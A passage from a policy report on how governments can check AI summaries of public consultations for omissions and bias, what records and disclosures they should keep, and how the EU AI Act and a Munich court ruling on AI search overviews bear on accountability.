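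appears at least once: 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

appears in a majority: about 16%

A majority vote would usually remove a point like this, though it is a sensible way to decide whether a label is right. To find omissions, an official should collect everything that any run included. The department's tool pools the themes from several passes through the responses, shuffling the responses each time, and takes a majority vote only when it assigns themes to responses.

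To test for bias, the official changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. An order test moves a letter from the beginning of the file to the middle. A name-swap test swaps the names on two submissions, or changes the minister named in the prompt. Each version needs several runs, because a single pair can differ by chance. For example, the engineer's warning might appear in nine of ten summaries when her letter comes first and in four of ten when it is in the middle. Even a gap that large would arise by chance in about 6% of such tests, so 20 or 30 runs of each version would be safer.

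Alessa and colleagues check for position bias without rerunning the summarizer. Software divides the source into thirds and scores how similar the summary is to each. It flags the summary if the score for the first third exceeds the score for the middle third by more than 0.05. This is enough to pick out documents for a person to read, but not to identify what is missing.

Repetition can't reveal a point that the model leaves out every time.

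### Comparing models, and using one to check another

A second model, preferably from another company, may include some of what the first always omits. The overlap between their summaries also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Say that one model reports 40 distinct points, another reports 35, and 28 appear in both. If their omissions are independent, the total is about

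40 × 35 / 28 = 50

Together they reported 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 points, so about three are missing from both. But models tend to omit the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

A model can also act as the checker. This costs very little, and it is how most of the measurements in this section were made. Researchers usually test such a checker by comparing its verdicts with people's. One common measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

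kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Checker's task | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting citation errors into types (Hirsch and colleagues) | 76%, kappa 0.62 | kappa 0.71 |
| Deciding whether one argument supports or attacks another (Cunningham and colleagues) | 68% to 74% for the Claude 4.5 models | 76.6% |
| Deciding whether two themes are the same (Department for Transport) | F1 of 0.8 | not reported |

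These checkers come fairly close to people, but the tests are small. The first used 50 sentences, so the true figure could be from about 62% to 87%. None of the tests measured how well a model detects omissions, and Fox and colleagues' tests of medical notes suggest that checkers are weakest at this.

A checker may also share the faults of the model it checks. In one of the three systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Mini wrote chapters of the reports and was also the judge. In the parliamentary study, Haiku mapped the arguments, but its own summaries mostly scored worse than Sonnet's, so there was no obvious favouritism. But a model that doesn't recognise why a missed dialysis appointment matters will overlook it both when it writes a summary and when it checks one.

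The safest division of labour is for a person to list the important points and for the model to search the summary for each. People still have to check some of the results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 points are missing from a set of summaries, and the model flags 60 of them, along with 90 points that are there. Only 40% of its 150 flags are right, and 40 omissions remain among the 850 points it passed. An official who rechecked a random 60 of those 850 would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one omission, enough to show that the model can't be trusted to check alone.

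### A list of what was left out

All these checks help the people who prepare a briefing. A minister could benefit directly from a short list of what the briefing excludes. For the ferry consultation, it might read:

- Themes found but not included: access to healthcare (9 responses), school transport (41), freight (63).
- Single responses that may affect whether the plan works: a harbour engineer reports that the pier can't take the new boat at low tide.
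- Organisations whose submissions the briefing doesn't cite: 14 of 60.
- Responses that made a point no theme covers: about 2,200.

The software often has most of this information already. In the Scottish trial, for example, Consult's long list contained most of it. If the department has kept both the long list and the final one, a program can compare them and show which items were dropped. This is much more reliable than asking a model what it left out, because the model may have access only to its own summary.

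Like the reminder in Enke's experiment, such a list should make readers less likely to neglect what they can't see. Somebody has to choose what goes on it, and it has to be short, because readers would miss the pier in a list of 200 minor themes just as they would with the briefing. The list also can't include anything the software never detected, so the random sample and the search for unusual responses are still needed.

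### What it would cost

The Independent Water Commission received its 50,000 responses in eight weeks. A department with a consultation of that size could run the following checks:

| Check | Amount of work | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, excluding standard campaign text | 300 responses, two readers | 16 |
| Unusual responses flagged by software | 500 responses, one reader | 13 |
| Claims against their sources | 60 claims | 10 |
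| Arguments for and against | 10 proposals | 5 |
| Planted submissions | 20, written and scored | 8 |
| Reruns, order and name swaps, second model | Setting up and comparing results | 10 |
| Omission list | One page | 4 |
| Total | | 66 |

The hours for reading responses are based on 1.6 minutes per response. That is the average time that users of the Department for Transport's tool reported for reviewing themes against a sample. The slowest user took 3 minutes, which would raise the total to 92 hours. Checking a claim is assumed to take 10 minutes, as it did for Hirsch and colleagues' annotators. The other four figures are guesses.

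Sixty-six hours is about nine working days for one person. It is three times as long as experts spent checking Consult's results for the water commission, but only about 5% of the 1,250 hours analysts would need to read all 50,000 responses at a minute and a half each. For a consultation with 300 responses, most of this work would be pointless, and somebody should read all of them instead.

A department that can spare only two or three days should start with the unusual responses and the omission list, which together take 17 hours. Checking the links can wait, because people who find themselves misquoted will often complain. The planted submissions and reruns test the software more than any one consultation, so one team could do them for every department that uses the same tool, and repeat them when the supplier changes the model.

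The readers should check the random sample next, starting with 300 responses. If they find a theme that the software missed, the Department for Transport advises them to keep reading until new themes stop appearing. They should then add the new themes to the list and have the software sort all the responses again, because a theme that wasn't on the list has a count of zero, however many people raised it.

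## Records, disclosure and legal duties

A department can run those checks on its own software, but an outsider can check a briefing only if somebody has kept the right documents and will show them. Suppose Anna Reid hears that the minister has approved the ferry timetable, and asks what happened to her warning about dialysis. To answer her, an investigator would need the six things listed in the table. The last column shows how much of this the British government has published about Consult, its tool for sorting consultation responses. That column is based on DSIT's entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.

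| What to keep | What it would show | What the entry for Consult contains |
|---|---|---|
| The responses as they arrived | Whether Reid's letter reached the department | Nothing about any particular consultation |
| The exact model and its settings | Which software processed the letter | "GPT-4o", without the exact version |
| The prompts, including standing instructions | Whether anyone told the model to leave out rare points | A description of each step, and the name of the public code |
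| The output of every run | Whether the model found the dialysis problem | Nothing |
| Human edits | Whether an official deleted it | A statement that users can edit the output |
| The version the minister read | Whether it was on page one, in an annex or missing | Nothing |

Comparing each version of the text with the next shows where the warning disappeared. If it is in the letters but not in the output, the model left it out, and the prompt may explain why. If it is in the output but not in the edited briefing, an official cut it. If it is in the edited briefing but not on the minister's page, the private office cut it. A department that hasn't kept the output can't tell whether the model or an official removed the warning, so it could blame the model for an official's decision.

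Nobody can reliably recreate the output later, because models summarise the same text differently from one run to the next and suppliers withdraw old versions. Under "model version", DSIT gives the date 1 February 2024, which identifies the version of the interface that connects Consult to the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o three months later, so an investigator couldn't use the date to find out which release of the model had sorted Reid's letter.

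In its entry, DSIT also acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about using AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider every response. The entry dates from May 2025 and still describes Consult as a tool in early development with a few test users, but Consult has since sorted 50,000 responses for the water commission. DSIT says there is no appeals process because Consult makes no decisions. Someone whose response was mislabelled would have to complain to the department that ran the consultation, but they wouldn't know about the label.

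When Consult assigns a theme to a response, it also records a reason. An auditor could use this to see why it put Reid's letter under "supports the timetable", although a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice.

Germany and Switzerland have public registers of government AI tools too. AlgorithmWatch found all three countries' registers useful, but they give only a limited picture of how the tools influence decisions. A register describes the tool itself rather than a single use of it, which is the subject of Reid's question.

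### Asking for ministers' prompts

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap with freedom of information requests. The best-known success is *New Scientist*'s request for the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The government released seven questions, including which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

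The release established that a minister's prompts can be public information. None of these seven prompts looks damaging, and they reveal little about briefings. But the question about small businesses assumes that adoption is slow, and such assumptions can influence a model's answer.

The government refused later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious". In British law a request can be vexatious because of the work it would cause, even if the person asking has a serious purpose, so the refusals don't prove that the prompts contained anything embarrassing. They suggest that it is easier to use the law to obtain seven prompts than the thousands that a department produces, where bias is much easier to find.

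AlgorithmWatch sent its own requests in Germany for prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot, usually Claude, his unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats the process, typically four or five times.

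Both statements could be true if the ministry regards this as private thinking. AlgorithmWatch doubts that a digital minister's structured thoughts can be separated from his job, and it is right that the distinction makes little sense for accountability. An idea that Claude added in the third round could end up in a bill whether or not the conversation was official. If a minister uses a private account, the ministry may have nothing to search. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its findings in April 2026. The chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had already said in a speech that he tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on a pension bill and that its suggestions included specific wording.

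Lawsuits can be more effective. A prompt used to help cancel American humanities grants became public as a court exhibit, but only after the cancellations.

### What "human in the loop" requires

Most government guidance relies on a person to catch AI's mistakes. Britain's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate what AI produces. Germany's federal guidelines ask for human oversight and traceable results, but let each authority decide which steps can use AI without losing that traceability.

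AlgorithmWatch objects that such documents affirm oversight without specifying what it involves. An official who skims a summary and approves it still counts as "in the loop". The Playbook also assumes that the reviewer can tell which parts of a document came from AI. Similarly, a reader who sees the label "AI helped to write this" still doesn't know what to do differently.

Evidence from earlier sections mostly supports this criticism. For example, asylum caseworkers reported only seven bad summaries in four months, and even carefully checking every sentence in a briefing doesn't reveal what it leaves out.

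Vague rules have some advantages, however. A single Playbook has to cover chatbots, consultation software and tools that nobody has built yet, and a detailed checklist could become just another form to fill in. Switzerland's AI competence network takes a different approach and says officials must be able to justify a decision based on a generative AI tool's results at any time. This tests whether officials understand their decisions, but an official who hadn't heard about dialysis could still give a convincing justification for approving the ferry timetable.

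AlgorithmWatch's own alternative is still tentative, and some of it is no more precise. In its draft principles, AlgorithmWatch tells officials to treat AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make, to show how they challenged or accepted those choices, and to record and discuss their experiences together. A usable rule for consultations would have to go further. For example, it could require an official who did not write the prompt to read 300 random responses, note every point missing from the summary, and save both the notes and the changes. The Consult trials show that keeping this kind of record is practical, because i.AI used reviewers' corrections to count how often the reviewers disagreed with the software.

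Irish departments have more specific rules, but these mainly cover writing. According to The Irish Times, the finance department doesn't let staff use AI to generate ministers' speeches or memos for the government. The transport department doesn't let them use it to draft answers to parliamentary questions, but allows it for first drafts of some other official documents. The health department permits generative AI only with an approved business case. The enterprise department lets staff use AI for research, first drafts and to support decisions, but they must be open about any significant use.

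The children's department requires staff to disclose when AI has generated content. This rule would probably not cover an official who reads an AI summary of 3,000 submissions and then writes the memo unaided. The department could close the gap by also requiring staff to disclose AI summaries they relied on.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is more demanding, but its strictest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Those people must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias",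 particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision.

These duties would produce only part of the record that Reid's investigator needs. The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. That log must include the input data that led to a match and who verified it. A log for a summarising tool might meet the Act's requirements even if it left out the prompt and the summary. Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. A British asylum appeal can take almost a year, so under a rule like this the logs could be gone before the judge saw the case.

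The provision on automation bias is better than nothing, but the experiments with biased chatbots and incomplete samples suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The main list for government tools is in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, law enforcement, migration and justice. On its wording, the tools in this report would fall roughly as follows if an EU government used them:

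| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or summarising a consultation for a minister | Almost certainly not | Annex III does not list policy advice |
| Giving a minister ideas through a general chatbot | Almost certainly not | The same |
| Summarising asylum interviews for caseworkers | Probably | Annex III lists tools that help authorities examine asylum applications |
| Summarising evidence for a judge | Probably | It lists tools that help courts research facts and law |
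| Summarising claims for benefits | Unclear | It lists tools that evaluate eligibility, which a summary may not do |

The Act therefore protects people in individual cases much better than it protects participants in a consultation, even though one briefing can affect millions of people.

Article 6(3) exempts some tools in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that providers themselves declare whether a tool qualifies. It may qualify, for example, because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as classifying documents. Another exemption covers tasks that only prepare for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives the example of file handling, including searching and "text and speech processing", and a provider could argue that this includes summarising.

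Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the exemptions must be interpreted narrowly, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that they would not apply to a tool within a larger system whose combined output materially influences an individual decision. Human involvement would not change whether a system is high-risk, according to the legal news site Mondaq, because human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status brings.

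For asylum summaries, much would depend on how caseworkers use them. A summary that refreshes the memory of somebody who has read all 50 pages looks preparatory. One that replaces the reading can decide what the caseworker knows about the applicant. The Home Office's pilot did not establish which of these was happening. A supplier who described the tool as a refresher could therefore claim an exemption that its actual use didn't justify. (Britain is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't govern the Home Office's own use.)

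None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them a few days before that deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- *2 August 2026:* transparency duties, which the Omnibus left mostly unchanged. Suppliers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable as AI-generated.
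- *2 December 2027:* high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including those used in migration and justice.
- *2 August 2028:* high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

The later dates are fixed, so late technical standards will not automatically delay them. Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule, and the original Act required them to comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged.

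The transparency duties barely cover briefings. A government that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest normally has to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty doesn't cover internal briefings, because they aren't published.

AlgorithmWatch had also feared that the Omnibus would end organisations' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The duty survived in a milder form. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that organisations must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy.

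### The Munich ruling on AI overviews

German courts have begun to decide who is responsible for the content of AI summaries. The most important ruling so far came from the Munich regional court on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a publishing company's name and the German word for "scam". The AI overview at the top of the results began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated firms and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions. The first source cited in the overview, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

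Google argued that the overview only summarised other people's websites, which users could check through the links. The court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement, for several reasons:

- The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice on what customers should do.
- It made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court gave this the most weight.
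- Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, and could compare the overview with its sources.
- The publisher could not sue the owners of the websites, because they had never made the false claims.

The court also found that the links did not excuse Google. A reader can understand the overview without opening them, and the possibility of disproving a statement through further research does not usually free the speaker from liability. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the contested claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

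The case also shows why somebody has to save the output. Google would not concede that the overviews had appeared, and by then searches were producing different text that warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The publisher could show what the earlier versions said because people had kept copies.

The ruling is only an interim injunction from a regional court, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. The court did not decide whether a company has to check an overview before anyone complains, since the publisher had complained twice. Nor did the court base its decision on the AI Act. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it held that the Act only allows people in the publisher's position to complain to the regulator.

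Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view and cites related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give a more authoritative answer. But a Berlin court ruled differently four days after the Munich decision, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It held that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and it refused to treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not damage to reputation, which may explain some of the difference.

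If a court applied the Munich court's reasoning to a government, a department that published an AI summary of a consultation could not easily blame the respondents for a false claim in the summary about a ferry company. Adding citations would not be enough to shift responsibility. This rule would be sensible because whoever turns 50,000 letters into one sentence has made a new statement.

The ruling would not help Reid. The publisher won because the overview contained false or unfounded claims about it. The court rejected its complaint about a conclusion that readers might draw but that the overview did not state, because an implied claim could be unlawful only if it was factual and readers would inevitably infer it. "Some respondents had concerns about winter sailings" is true and harms nobody's reputation, so under this reasoning a person whose evidence was left out would have no grounds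 to sue.

### Objections to fuller records

Storing the records would cost very little. If 50,000 responses average 150 words each, they take up about 45 megabytes as plain text, less than many short videos. Reading records before release is what costs money. Redbox, the British government's former chatbot, handled about 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. If an official spent two minutes checking each one for secrets and personal details, that would take

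30,000 × 2 / 60 = 1,000 hours a week

or about 27 full-time staff. This is a good argument against publishing every prompt, but a weak one against keeping them. A department could store everything and prepare full records for publication only for its most important decisions.

When people complain about extra work, AlgorithmWatch replies that safeguards and the friction they cause are integral to democracy. That is true of some friction, but an official with a deadline needs a better reason to fill in a particular form. Software should save the prompt, output and edits automatically, so that people spend their time on judgments only they can make.

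Privacy is a stronger objection. Three dialysis patients on a small island would be easy to identify even without their names, and an asylum transcript could endanger the applicant's family. So a department often cannot publish the raw material. But it can publish its prompts and list of themes without publishing any letters, and it can show people the summary of their own evidence. For example, it can show Nadia Karim the summary of her asylum interview without violating her privacy.

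The hardest objection to answer is that officials need to be candid. An official who asks a chatbot for the weakest part of the minister's plan is doing the job well, but might not ask if a newspaper could print the question the following week. The official might also switch to a private phone, which would leave the department with no record. Wildberger's case suggests how easily a ministry can treat such use as unofficial.

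Much of a briefing record, however, consists of facts about how the department handled evidence rather than candid advice. These include the number of people who raised a theme, the version of the model used and the themes left out for lack of space. Britain's Freedom of Information Act already makes a similar distinction. When a department considers withholding information about policy, it must take account of the particular public interest in disclosing facts that provided background to the decision.

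A government could delay releasing the prompts and drafts themselves. A two-year delay would protect most officials from immediate embarrassment and still let historians and researchers learn from the material. But the release would come too late for patients who had missed dialysis in the first winter. The government should therefore publish the facts about the evidence with the decision, before the timetable starts, even if the drafts stay closed.

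Another option is to show everything to auditors and nobody else. An auditor could take 50 briefings a year, repeat the prompts with a different minister's name, and compare the summaries with the original letters. With access to many officials' records, the auditor could also check whether chatbots are giving the whole government the same slanted answer, which a reviewer who sees only one official's records can't do. The auditor could publish the error rates without publishing the prompts.

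The public would have to trust the auditor, who would need enough independence to report bad results and enough staff to find them. Auditors also can't replace the people who supplied the evidence. An auditor might read Reid's letter and agree that "some concerns about winter sailings" was a fair summary, but Reid would know immediately that it left out her patients.
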